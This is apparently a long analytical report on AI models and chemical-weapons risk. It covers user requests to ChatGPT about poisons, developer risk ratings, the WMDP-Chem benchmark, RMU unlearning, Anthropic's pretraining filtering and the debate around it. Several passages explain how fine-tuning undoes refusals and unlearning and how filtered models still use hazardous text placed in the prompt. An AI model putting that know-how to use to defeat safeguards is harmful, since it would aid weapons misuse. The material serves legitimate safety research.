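The most direct public evidence of demand is a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that hundreds of users around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons. Most of the requests concerned poisons, according to OpenAI's account as relayed by Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. OpenAI banned the users but, according to the Journal, did not notify the authorities. The law does not require it to, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. OpenAI told the Journal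 that it refers requests to the police when it judges that they point to a credible danger.

"Hundreds" is hard to interpret. Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, whereas The Decoder says they have accumulated since then. The figure covers only users OpenAI knew about, and it may include people who were curious, writing a novel or testing the system. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the known cases are roughly one in a million, but even one serious poisoner would matter a great deal. ChatGPT answered some of the requests, though the press accounts do not establish that anyone used its help to poison another person.

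For filtering, the fact that the majority involved poisons matters more than the total. Many poisons are medicines or household products that no weapons treaty mentions, so a blocklist based on the treaty schedules would miss much of what these users apparently wanted. A broader blocklist would affect pharmacists, toxicologists and parents whose child has swallowed something. OpenAI faced a similar problem with refusals. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting, executives told staff that the models should not refuse too often because they did not want to block health researchers.

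Pearl observes that most of the help chatbots have allegedly given violent people so far has been general advice and encouragement. He mentions a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot about modifying motorcycles, and suggests that a good book would probably have served them as well. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk by giving fast, tailored explanations about poisons, or mainly save people the trouble of searching for material that is already public.

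### Ratings that combine two kinds of weapon

Developers also publish their own judgements of how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, treats biological and chemical capability as a single category and rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 OpenAI executives expected some successors of the reasoning model o3 to reach that level, and that the company called such help "novice uplift".

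The following month, as a precaution, OpenAI applied the High rating to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks for users. The public warning was mainly about biology. *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* (Nolan, 2025) describes a concern that the agent could help novices create biological threats. The Decoder, again citing the Journal, says that OpenAI also flagged GPT-5 internally as high-risk that summer and lowered its rating in the autumn.

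Anthropic has separate thresholds for novel and non-novel chemical or biological weapons. In September 2026 it found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold for non-novel weapons, meaning kinds that already exist, but not the one for novel weapons. This fits the replies to the 2022 experiment, because the literature that models learn from contains knowledge about existing weapons, whereas a new weapon would require design and testing that no text contains.

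A model can cross either company's threshold through its capabilities in chemistry or biology, so the ratings are weak evidence about chemistry alone. Both companies also designed their thresholds around catastrophes. A model that helped someone poison one person would not necessarily cross either threshold, even though requests about poisons appear to be the more common kind.

*Mind the Chemical Gap*, published in the newsletter osint4cbrne, attributes this imbalance to evaluators' reasonable decision to concentrate first on biological agents, whose worst case is worse because they can reproduce and spread. RAND, an American research institute, has compared 27 frontier models on eight tests of biological knowledge. But chemistry and biology involve different materials, supply chains and methods of production, so a model could improve in chemistry without scoring higher on a biological test,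 or cross a combined threshold without improving in chemistry at all. There are chemical tests, including WMDP-Chem, the subject of the next section. According to osint4cbrne, they measure whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, reasons about it or refuses to discuss it, but none of them shows whether a model could help an inspector detect a weapons programme.

### Trials of chemical uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with other sources alone. Measuring it requires a controlled trial, in which researchers give similar people the same task, let only some of them use the model, and compare the results. A knowledge test can't replace the trial, because a model's correct answer may be one that a beginner could have found with a search engine or one that a beginner can't put into practice.

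Most of the published trials concern biology. For example, a trial by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), which osint4cbrne cites, tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. At least one earlier trial, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), included chemistry. Meta had small teams spend six hours writing plans for fictitious chemical or biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with Llama 3 as well. Meta found no significant uplift, including when it analysed the chemical scenarios separately.

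That result offers limited reassurance in 2026. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, and the teams only wrote plans, which did not test the practical skill that the OPCW's advisers identified as one of the traditional barriers. No published trial seems to have measured whether a current model helps beginners carry out hazardous chemistry in a laboratory, although a developer or government may have run one privately.

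Such a trial could use a harmless compound that is about as hard to make as a real weapon. Researchers could ask beginners to make it, give all of them the internet and half of them a model as well, and compare how many succeed and how pure their product is. Choosing the compound would be the difficult part, since success with an easy one would prove little, and matching the difficulty of a real weapon closely enough to be informative could reveal which skills matter most.

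## WMDP-Chem: measuring hazardous chemistry knowledge and trying to unlearn it

A multiple-choice test is much cheaper than a laboratory trial of uplift, which would take volunteers, equipment and months of work. Anyone with access to a model can run the test. WMDP-Chem is a widely used test of hazardous chemistry knowledge. It is part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released WMDP in March 2024 with the data company Scale AI and a group of academics and consultants. WMDP is meant to measure hazardous knowledge in models and to test ways of removing it. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of developing it at more than $200,000.

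### Writing questions near the hazard

A public list of questions and answers about making weapons would itself help someone make one, so the benchmark's writers asked about closely related knowledge: prerequisites, neighbouring topics, and components of larger tasks. Similarly, an examiner could estimate whether a student knows how to make aspirin by asking how chemists purify similar solids, without asking for the procedure. In chemistry, questions on a single topic such as synthesis can range from harmless to very sensitive, so the writers collected ones near the boundary.

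This approach assumes that a model that can answer questions about the neighbouring material can also answer questions about the sensitive material. Li and colleagues checked this for biology, using 122 questions they had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on those questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. The paper describes no such check for chemistry, so the link between WMDP-Chem scores and knowledge of more dangerous chemistry depends on the question writers' judgement.

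At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team dropped any that an expert flagged as sensitive. Biology and chemistry caused the most concern, so two more specialists reviewed each question in those fields for sensitivity alone. Outside lawyers then checked the benchmark against US export-control rules. The first release had 4,157 questions, including 412 on chemistry. The later conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668, including 408 on chemistry.

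The first release sorted the chemistry questions as follows. They cover explosives as well as chemical weapons.

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| General knowledge of the materials and their properties | 130 |
| Synthesis | 78 |
| Deployment | 65 |
| Miscellaneous | 42 |
| Sourcing of materials | 41 |
| Analysis and verification | 21 |
| Purification | 20 |
| Avoiding detection | 15 |

Almost a third of the questions are about general knowledge, much of which a toxicologist or a safety officer would also need. Synthesis, purification and analysis together make up 29%. Developers usually publish a single score for the whole set, so two models with the same score may have answered quite different questions correctly.

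Each question has four options. In the standard method, a program gives the model the question and options, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token. The most probable letter counts as the answer. The model writes no text, so it cannot refuse.

Guessing gives 25% on average, which makes scores look higher than the knowledge behind them. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 62.5% would then mean it knew half the answers, and 43% would mean it knew about a quarter. Real models also rule out some wrong options, so this is only a rough guide.

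### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, scored 59.7% on chemistry. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models available by July 2025, and the best scored nearly 80%. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with other open models, including Kimi K3 and two versions of GLM, all from Chinese developers.

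| Test | Model | WMDP-Chem score |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Zephyr-7B | 44.2% |
| | Yi-34B | 54.4% |
| | GPT-4 | 59.7% |
| Shanghai AI Lab, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2% |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 69.4% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 78.9% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.4% |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | Beam | 62.4% |
| | Kimi K3 | 77.0% |
| | GLM-5.2 | 77.5% |
| | GLM-5.3 | 78.2% |

The top score was no higher in 2026 than in 2025, but models may still have improved, because the two tests were run differently. In 2026, Reflection AI used the letter-probability method, which doesn't let models work through a problem before answering. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab let reasoning models think first, which raised scores by 3 to 7 points for the models it tested both ways. Qwen 3 32B, for example, went from 60.3% to 67.2%. Beam and its rivals might therefore have scored higher under the 2025 rules. Reflection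 AI also left out the leading closed models.

Small differences in the table mean little, because with 408 questions, a score near 78% has a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction. GLM-5.3's lead over Kimi K3 is about five questions, which is within that margin.

All 18 models in the 2025 tests scored above the human baseline of 43.3%, which comes from two domain experts who worked without outside resources. This mainly shows that the models recall a wider range of facts than two people do. The test covers everything from physical properties to procurement, which no specialist remembers in full, and an expert would normally look things up. Shanghai AI Lab interprets the result as a sign that hazardous chemical knowledge has become widely available and that the barriers for attackers are lower. That seems too strong, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs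 on a good home computer, beat the experts by ten points, and few chemists would consider it a substitute for a colleague.

### What a high score leaves open

A high score is weak evidence that a model could help make a weapon. Choosing the right answer from four options is easier than producing it without them, as a person with a real problem would need the model to do. Reflection AI points out, as Li and colleagues did in 2024, that the test does not show whether a model can combine what it knows in a task with many steps. Li and colleagues also describe obstacles that no question can test, such as obtaining materials and running difficult reactions without a proper laboratory. The questions have also been on the public web since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

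Other chemistry tests also suggest that the high scores reflect recall more than broad competence. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 79.4% on WMDP-Chem, but only 40.9% on questions about toxicity and laboratory safety and 60.2% on predicting whether molecules were toxic. The highest score by any model on the toxicity and safety questions was 47.7%.

The few trials with people give the same impression. The Meta trial described in the previous section found no significant uplift from Llama 3, although the largest Llama 3.1 model answers 69.4% of the chemistry questions correctly. Shanghai AI Lab cites this trial and several others, mostly on biology, and accepts that benchmark scores may not translate into real help. However, all of those trials used much weaker models than today's.

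WMDP-Chem also doesn't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. DeepSeek-V3 scored 77.2% on it and refused only 3.3% of a set of harmful chemistry questions. It refused 47.6% of another set of unsafe requests, so the refusal rate depends heavily on the test.

### What a low score leaves open

A low score is better evidence than a high one, because a model that doesn't know the neighbouring material probably doesn't know the sensitive material either. Li and colleagues also consider this the more reliable inference. But a low score doesn't show why the model lacks the knowledge. A developer may have removed it on purpose, or the model may be weak in general.

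The scores in Shanghai AI Lab's report suggest that WMDP-Chem results depend largely on general ability. The report also lists results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice academic knowledge test MMLU. Across the 21 entries in its tables (three models appear twice, with and without reasoning), the correlation between MMLU-Pro and WMDP-Chem scores works out at about 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. Llama 3.1 8B comes last on both tests.

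Li and colleagues tried to remove biology and computer-security knowledge from Zephyr-7B using SSD, an older unlearning method that weakens the parts of a model that matter most for the unwanted text. The model's chemistry score also fell, from 44.2% to 35.9%, but its score on MMLU, a general test, fell from 58.5% to 41.5%, so SSD had damaged the whole model. Any claim that a method removed hazardous chemistry knowledge therefore needs results from a general test, and preferably from a test of ordinary chemistry too. The same applies to models trained on a filtered corpus.

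Combining the measures into one number makes the problem worse. Shanghai AI Lab proposes a warning threshold for chemistry based on the average of five results: the error rates on three knowledge tests, including WMDP-Chem, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful requests. Under the proposal, models that average below 51.3% should get extra safeguards. Only Llama 3.1 8B, of the 18 models, clears the threshold. It refuses harmful requests more often than most of the others, but its score is also higher because it knows less chemistry. A model that knew more chemistry and refused just as often would get a lower safety score.

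### How RMU works

The best-known unlearning method to come out of WMDP is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which scrambles the model's activations when a text is hazardous. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer computes from the text and passes to the next layer, and they encode the information the model has extracted so far.

1. The developer collects two sets of text. One contains material close to the hazardous knowledge, such as research papers on dangerous viruses. The other contains ordinary text, and Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles.
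2. The developer picks one layer of the model and one random direction, which stays the same throughout. A random direction is simply a list of random numbers as long as the layer's activations.
3. The model reads hazardous text. The program measures how far its activations are from a point a long way out in the random direction.
4. The model reads ordinary text. The program measures how far its activations have moved from those of an untouched copy of the model.
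5. The program adjusts the weights in the chosen layer and the two before it to reduce both distances, then repeats from step 3 with new text.

The quantity that the program reduces is

`L = ‖h_new(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α·‖h_new(ordinary) − h_old(ordinary)‖²`

Here h stands for the activations, u is the random direction, c sets how far out the target lies, and α sets how much the ordinary text counts. Suppose a layer had only two activations, 3 and 1 for a hazardous sentence, and the target was 6 and 8. The squared distance would be 3² + 7² = 58, and training would push it towards zero. An ordinary sentence starts at a distance of zero, and any change in its activations adds to the total.

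If this succeeds, the later layers receive numbers that contain almost no information about a hazardous text, so the model's answers are close to guesses. Unlearning doesn't use the WMDP questions, so a drop in the model's score on them means the effect has spread from the papers to questions on the same subjects.

In the first release, Li and colleagues used CUT, a forerunner of RMU that differs mainly in the direction it pushes the model's activations. They took the activations for a prompt that called the model a novice at some topic and subtracted those for a prompt that called it an expert. CUT pushed the activations for hazardous text along this difference, towards the novice. RMU later used a random direction instead.

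### What happened to chemistry

Li and colleagues used CUT to unlearn hazardous knowledge in biology and computer security, but not in chemistry. They tested chemistry knowledge to see how unlearning the other two subjects affected it.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before → after | Yi-34B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5% → 29.3% | 76.3% → 30.9% |
| WMDP computer security | 42.9% → 24.9% | 45.8% → 29.2% |
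| WMDP-Chem | 44.2% → 40.5% | 54.4% → 50.2% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5% → 57.0% | 72.9% → 69.0% |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3% → 64.6% | 88.2% → 81.9% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% → 22.9% | 56.6% → 27.7% |

Scores on the two target subjects fell close to the level of random guessing, while chemistry scores fell about four points. In Yi-34B, the chemistry drop was almost the same as the drop on MMLU as a whole, so it may reflect a general decline in ability more than lost knowledge of weapons. A developer who wants to remove hazardous chemistry knowledge can't expect that removing hazardous biology knowledge will also do this.

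The paper gives little explanation for leaving chemistry out. Li and colleagues write that WMDP-Chem is useful for measuring hazards, but that they were less sure whether unlearning chemistry would be worth the damage to the model's general abilities. They were more confident about biology, where they thought some categories of knowledge were mainly useful for attacks.

Their other results suggest the doubt was reasonable. CUT left Zephyr-7B's knowledge of college biology almost intact but reduced its performance on virology, including introductory virology, to guessing. Most of the harm fell on the field next to the target, which for chemistry would include toxicology, pesticide research and industrial safety. The paper reports no score for college chemistry, so even the side effects of the biology unlearning on ordinary chemistry are unknown.

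In an experiment with harmless subjects, how much unlearning damaged other knowledge depended on the subject. When Li and colleagues had Zephyr-7B unlearn physics, its physics score fell from 38.8% to 22.2%, while its mathematics score fell by only about one point. When the model unlearned law, its score on the two target subjects, international and professional law, fell from 56.7% to 22.9%. But its score on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 32.4%, and its overall MMLU score fell by almost eight points. Chemistry would probably be more like law, because hazardous and ordinary syntheses use many of the same techniques.

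The ordinary text in these experiments was Wikipedia articles on every subject, which do little to protect the model's knowledge of virology in particular. Li and colleagues had also prepared a set of general biology papers, but CUT worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the text to be unlearned, apparently because similar text retaught the model some of the unlearned material. A chemistry version would face the same conflict, because the text that would best protect ordinary chemistry knowledge is also the most likely to bring back the knowledge that the developer wanted to remove.

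Li and colleagues proposed access controls so that unlearning would not deprive researchers of knowledge they need. A company would give the public the unlearned model and let approved researchers use the original after checking their identity and purpose. An approved toxicologist would lose only the time spent applying. They acknowledge that CUT was meant for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

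Unlearning research has continued without settling the question for chemistry. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) introduces a method that, on two small models, lowers biology and computer-security scores more than RMU does, with slightly better MMLU results. The paper lists WMDP-Chem as part of the benchmark but does not test on it. More precise unlearning would help chemistry more than most fields, but it would not make the unlearning durable. Researchers later recovered unlearned knowledge from models whose scores had fallen to the guessing level, which is a large part of why attention moved to the training corpus.

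## Anthropic's experiment in filtering weapons information from pretraining data

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to keep weapons knowledge out of a model from the start, whereas unlearning begins with a model that already has it. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) scored the documents in a pretraining corpus for information about CBRN weapons, removed those with the highest scores, and trained models from scratch on the rest. They reported on 19 August 2025 that the filtered model did worse on questions about weapons and showed no significant loss elsewhere. A few months later, another Anthropic employee gave a much less favourable account of filtering.

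### Five kinds of classifier

The simplest classifier, named-entity matching, measured how densely each document used names from the team's list of those connected with CBRN weapons. A 1,000-word page containing 20 listed names would have a density of 2%. The method is a blocklist that gives a score instead of a yes or no, and it has the same weakness as a control list. A safety data sheet that repeats a chemical's name in every section would score higher than a thesis chapter that names it once.

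FastText, a fast and fairly old text classifier, learns from labelled examples which words and pairs of neighbouring words are typical of harmful documents. It can distinguish "boiling point" from "point" alone, but it can't capture how one sentence relates to the next.

Holdout loss compares an ordinary language model with what the team calls a canary model, which has been fine-tuned on harmful CBRN documents or given them as examples in its prompt. The method uses each model's perplexity on a document, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that came next. If the ordinary model has a perplexity of 12 on a document and the canary model has 7, the gap suggests that the document resembles the harmful ones. On a bread recipe, both models might have a perplexity of about 9, so the recipe would pass the filter.

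The other two kinds rely on a "constitution", a written description of what counts as harmful. For the prompted classifier, the team gave the constitution to a large model and asked it to flag documents. For the fine-tuned classifier, the team trained a small model on labelled examples. Anthropic also uses constitutions to train the classifiers that check requests and answers in its deployed models, as its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains.

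| Classifier | What it runs on | Relative cost | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | very high | 0.96 |
| Fine-tuned | a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku | moderate | 0.94 |
| Holdout loss | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | very high | below 0.94 |
| FastText | word and word-pair statistics | orders of magnitude below the small model | below 0.94 |
| Named entities | a list of names | lowest | not measured |

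Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so the team used the small fine-tuned model for the main scan. On the team's test documents, the small model's F1 score was only 0.02 lower than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

### What the F1 scores measure

The team had no labelled collection of harmful and harmless documents, so it generated one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. A "helpful-only" version of the same model, which had not been trained to refuse, wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP.

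This was a sensible way to get labels without collecting real weapons documents, and using ordinary science as the harmless half made the test harder than a comparison with random web pages. But a classifier can do well on answers to exam questions, which are short, tidy and about one thing, and still do badly on a pretraining corpus. The corpus contains patents, scanned books, forum threads and papers in which two sensitive paragraphs may appear among thirty pages of routine chemistry.

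The scores are also a poor guide to how much harmless text the filter would remove from a real corpus. If half the test documents were harmful and the fine-tuned classifier had precision and recall of 0.94, it would have wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless documents. With the same error rates in a corpus where one document in 1,000 is harmful, it would remove about 64 harmless documents for every harmful one it caught. The real ratio was probably much lower, because most web pages look nothing like chemistry answers and the team could choose a stricter threshold. Chen and colleagues also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched what the filter was meant to remove, but they give no count, and reading flagged documents can't show what a filter has missed.

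### Thresholds and paired models

A classifier of this kind scores each document, and the developer sets the threshold above which documents are removed. Suppose a history of the Chemical Weapons Convention scores 0.2, a review of how a class of pesticides affects the nervous system scores 0.7, and working instructions for a weapon score 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 removes only the instructions, while a threshold of 0.6 also removes the review. Removing the review makes the model less useful to toxicologists, and makes it safer only if the review would have helped an attacker.

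To find out how a threshold affects a model, the team trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. Filtering removes documents, and the second model might do worse simply because it trained on fewer of them. The team therefore started from a larger pool, so that both models trained on the same number of documents. The post doesn't specify whether the extra documents covered similar subjects, a question that came up again in the later argument.

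All the results compare the filtered model with its unfiltered partner. For multiple-choice questions, the team first subtracted what guessing would achieve:

`score = (accuracy with filtering − guessing) / (accuracy without filtering − guessing)`

A score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing, and 0 means that it reduced the model to guessing. For prose and code, the team used perplexity, where lower is better, so it divided the perplexity with filtering by the perplexity without it and subtracted the result from 2. If filtering raised perplexity from 10 to 10.2, the score would be 2 − 1.02, or 0.98. A useful filter should score well below 1 on weapons questions and close to 1 on everything else.

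### A third of a small margin

The harmful-knowledge test consisted of WMDP questions. Filtering at a threshold of 0.939 lowered a medium-sized model's accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the unfiltered model was 8.7 points above chance and the filtered one 5.8. Dividing 5.8 by 8.7 gives a score of 0.67, which corresponds to the 33% reduction reported at the top of the post.

Both descriptions of the result are correct, but the 33% reduction was from a low starting point. By the rough formula in the previous section, which assumes that a model either has learned an answer or picks one at random, the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. A reader who sees only "33%" may overestimate how much weapons knowledge the filtering removed. Each accuracy figure also has a margin of error of ±0.4 points. If the errors are independent,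 the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 28 to 39%, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The unfiltered model was weak to begin with. Even Zephyr-7B, the small model in the unlearning experiments, scored at least 44% in both biology and chemistry before any unlearning. The same filter's effect on a much stronger model is hard to predict. If it again removed a third of the margin over guessing, a model that scored 80% would drop to about 62%. By the same rough formula, that model could still answer about half the questions without guessing.

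The proportion may change with model size, however. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering became more effective as models grew. It removed individual tokens instead of whole documents and used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

### What happened to ordinary science

Filtering too aggressively mainly damaged the model's answers to chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, so the team compared its filters mainly by how well they removed weapons knowledge while preserving knowledge of natural science. At the chosen threshold, the model showed no significant loss on natural science, MMLU as a whole, code or prose. Mathematics results were noisier, and filtering seemed to hurt them at some thresholds and help them at others, with no clear pattern. The drop in mathematics at 0.939 was not significant.

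This result is better than unlearning's in neighbouring subjects, but the comparison is not quite fair. MMLU tests textbook science. Unlearning damaged performance in virology but not in college biology, and Chen and colleagues report no comparable test of toxicology, pesticide chemistry or industrial safety, the legitimate fields whose documents a CBRN classifier is most likely to flag. A weak model also has little advanced chemistry to lose, so an experiment at this size could easily miss damage that a working chemist would notice in a large model.

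The results don't separate chemistry from biology, because the post gives only one figure for CBRN and one for natural science. The CBRN figure can't cover all four kinds of weapon, because WMDP has no radiological or nuclear sections. If the team used every biology and chemistry question in the benchmark, biology would outnumber chemistry by about three to one. The overall drop of 2.9 points could then come from a drop of about 3.8 points in biology and none in chemistry. The study is therefore good evidence that filtering can reduce some knowledge related to weapons, but much weaker evidence about chemical weapons in particular.

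### Two additions that did not help

The team also tried combining the fine-tuned classifier with others. In one version, either the classifier or named-entity matching could flag a document, but this brought no consistent improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier was already catching most documents containing the listed names. For chemistry, this suggests that a list of substances may add little to a filter that processes the whole text.

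The other version added the prompted classifier as a second stage. Models trained on data from this two-stage filter did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. This was unexpected, because the prompted classifier had the highest F1 of any classifier, and removing even a few of the right documents should have lowered the models' scores.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones on which the prompted classifier did well. Or the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model can learn it from many examples. A third, simpler possibility is that the second stage cleared most of what the first had flagged. The filtered data would then have been almost the same as the unfiltered data, and a small increase could be noise. Whichever explanation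 is right, developers shouldn't choose a filter by its F1 on synthetic documents alone, since the team found the problem only by training models on the filtered data.

The post does not establish how well the effect would hold up if an attacker fine-tuned the model on harmful text. It recommends studying this in future work and cites a concurrent study, co-written by Kyle O'Brien, that had tested it on open-weight models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed Anthropic's results as similar to his own.

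### The case against filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, later explained on X why the company had decided that filtering was not the right fit for chemical and biological weapons. He posted this in 2026, probably in the first few months, judging by O'Brien's reply, in which he calls his August 2025 paper last year's work and says that a study he hopes to do in 2026 may have to wait until the second half of the year.

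Wei said filtering is attractive because if a model knows little about a dangerous subject, it matters less that someone might trick it into answering or steal its weights. He gave three reasons for doubt. First, removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had a fairly small effect on what models could do in those areas. Second, removing more had mixed results, and he expected an effective filter to remove so much chemistry and biology that models would be much less useful to scientists. Third, models increasingly use tools to look things up, so what they remember from training matters less. Anthropic had also tried filtering what those tools retrieve, but Wei said this did not give enough assurance. He preferred runtime classifiers, which Anthropic can update when a new attack appears, but said the balance could be different for other risks.

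Wei's first point may not contradict the August study. The drop of 2.9 percentage points, a 33% reduction, is encouraging as evidence that filtering works at all, but it is small if the goal is a model that can't help with weapons. Wei gave no figures, so it isn't clear whether he meant this experiment, a later one, or both.

O'Brien thought accounts like Wei's were useful but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind about filtering. He asked:

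- how much dangerous knowledge the filters removed, compared with nearby legitimate knowledge;
- whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a pipeline with several stages;
- whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on neighbouring subjects, or given the model extra safe material afterwards;
- whether the tests were textbook questions or realistic tasks designed by experts;
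- whether Anthropic had run the experiments Wei described or extrapolated from simpler ones.

The choice of replacement documents could matter a lot for chemistry. O'Brien said that in his own project, filling the gaps with additional general biology had prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A chemistry filter could similarly replace a document on a nerve agent with one on, for example, how pesticides break down in soil. If Anthropic filled the gaps with random web pages, its broad filter would have looked more harmful to science than it needed to be. Wei doesn't say in his post what Anthropic used, and the company doesn't seem to have published the experiments behind the post.

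The point about tools is harder to answer. Even a perfect filter can't stop a model from finding a procedure on the web and reading it while it works. *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien's own paper, reports that filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. A developer therefore needs some way to monitor what a model does with search results. If that monitoring works well, filtering adds less, though it would still help when the monitoring fails. A model that has to look up every step also gives a monitor more to detect than one that answers from memory, although Wei might reply that this is a modest gain for the loss of chemistry knowledge.

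O'Brien and Wei disagree less about open-weight models. O'Brien accepts that people can reasonably debate filtering's harm to science for closed models like Claude, because their developers can add safeguards that don't last on a downloaded model. Wei assumes the company keeps its model on its own servers.

### One model for the public, another for specialists

O'Brien also suggested a way to avoid much of the trade-off. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and then make two versions of it. Nearly all users would get the general version, which might know science up to about the first year of a doctorate. The other version would be trained further on the material that the filter had removed, and only registered specialists, such as biologists, could use it. This proposal assumes that few people need the sensitive knowledge and that most of the risk comes from the general public.

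For chemistry, the first assumption seems right for working procedures but doubtful for toxicity and handling. A farmer with a pesticide spill or a nurse on a night shift may need toxicity and handling information but is unlikely to have registered as a specialist. A filter would have to leave this information in the general model, so it would need to distinguish a substance's properties from the instructions for making it.

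Cost is another difficulty. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, and says that training two frontier models would be prohibitively expensive. O'Brien's plan would be cheaper, since both versions share most of their training. But Anthropic can already treat specialists differently without a second model. When it released Claude Opus 4, it had a system for exempting vetted organisations from some runtime classifiers.

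In the same post, Anthropic describes GRAM, an experimental alternative it developed with the research company AE Studio. GRAM adds a removable group of artificial neurons to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, for example, the general weights stay frozen and only the virology group changes. The developer can later delete that group from the public version of the model and keep it in a version for a vetted laboratory. With four subjects, one training run gives 16 possible versions, because each group can be kept or deleted.

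In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group of weights worked about as well as filtering the subject out of the training data. It also resisted attempts to retrain the knowledge about as well as filtering did, whereas a small amount of fine-tuning reversed an unlearning method. The tests covered virology, computer security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, but not chemistry. Chemistry could be harder to isolate because much of a hazardous synthesis is ordinary laboratory technique, which the general weights would learn from harmless text. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be impossible to separate some dual-use knowledge cleanly. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a practical task. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model.

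### What Anthropic has filtered from its own models

Five days before the August 2025 study appeared, a researcher said in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter their data but were too secretive for outsiders to know whether they did. The study showed that Anthropic had built a filter and trained experimental models with it, but did not report that any released Claude model had been trained the same way.

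One participant in the online discussion of Wei's post claimed that Anthropic had filtered some CBRN material from the training data of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, hoping to keep the model below the company's threshold for stricter safeguards. A model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons.

Anthropic's documents neither confirm nor refute the claim. The *System Card* (2025), the safety report for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, says the company used several methods to clean and filter the training data, "including deduplication and classification". Classification could mean a weapons filter, but developers also use classifiers to remove spam and badly written pages. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the stricter safeguards for Opus 4, lists runtime classifiers,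 monitoring, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and access controls. It does not list pretraining filtering, but a report on deployment and security safeguards might omit that even if Anthropic had used it.

Even if Anthropic filtered the data, it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold for stricter safeguards, so it applied them as a precaution. At launch, the runtime classifiers covered biological weapons but not chemical ones. Anthropic ran no chemical-risk tests of its own on Opus 4, relying instead on analysis by British and American government institutes. It mentioned "some mitigations for chemical risks" but did not name them.

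Later disclosures are no more specific. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), published in July for Claude Opus 5, mentions filtering, scoring, moderation and blocking only as ways to remove illegal content. Much dual-use chemistry is legal to publish, so a filter for illegal material might not remove it. In the form's optional space for other information about data processing, Anthropic wrote "Not applicable". For the more recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, the company again refers only to several methods of data cleaning and filtering. A chemist who gets a poor answer from one of these models cannot tell whether a filter removed the relevant papers or the model never learned them well.

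## Deep Ignorance and later filtering experiments on open-weight models

Jerry Wei's case against filtering applies to models that stay on the developer's servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, runtime classifiers no longer protect the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Many governments have expressed concern about the lack of safeguards for such models, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous* (2025).

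Refusals and unlearning offer little more protection. *Deep Ignorance* reports that researchers have consistently undone existing safeguards within several hundred steps of further training, where each step is one adjustment of the weights based on a small batch of text. The extra training only had to bring back into use knowledge the model already had. If the model never learned the knowledge, someone has to find suitable text and train the model on it, which should take longer. Several experiments have measured how much longer, and how much harmless science a filter removes along with its target.

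### A blocklist, then a classifier

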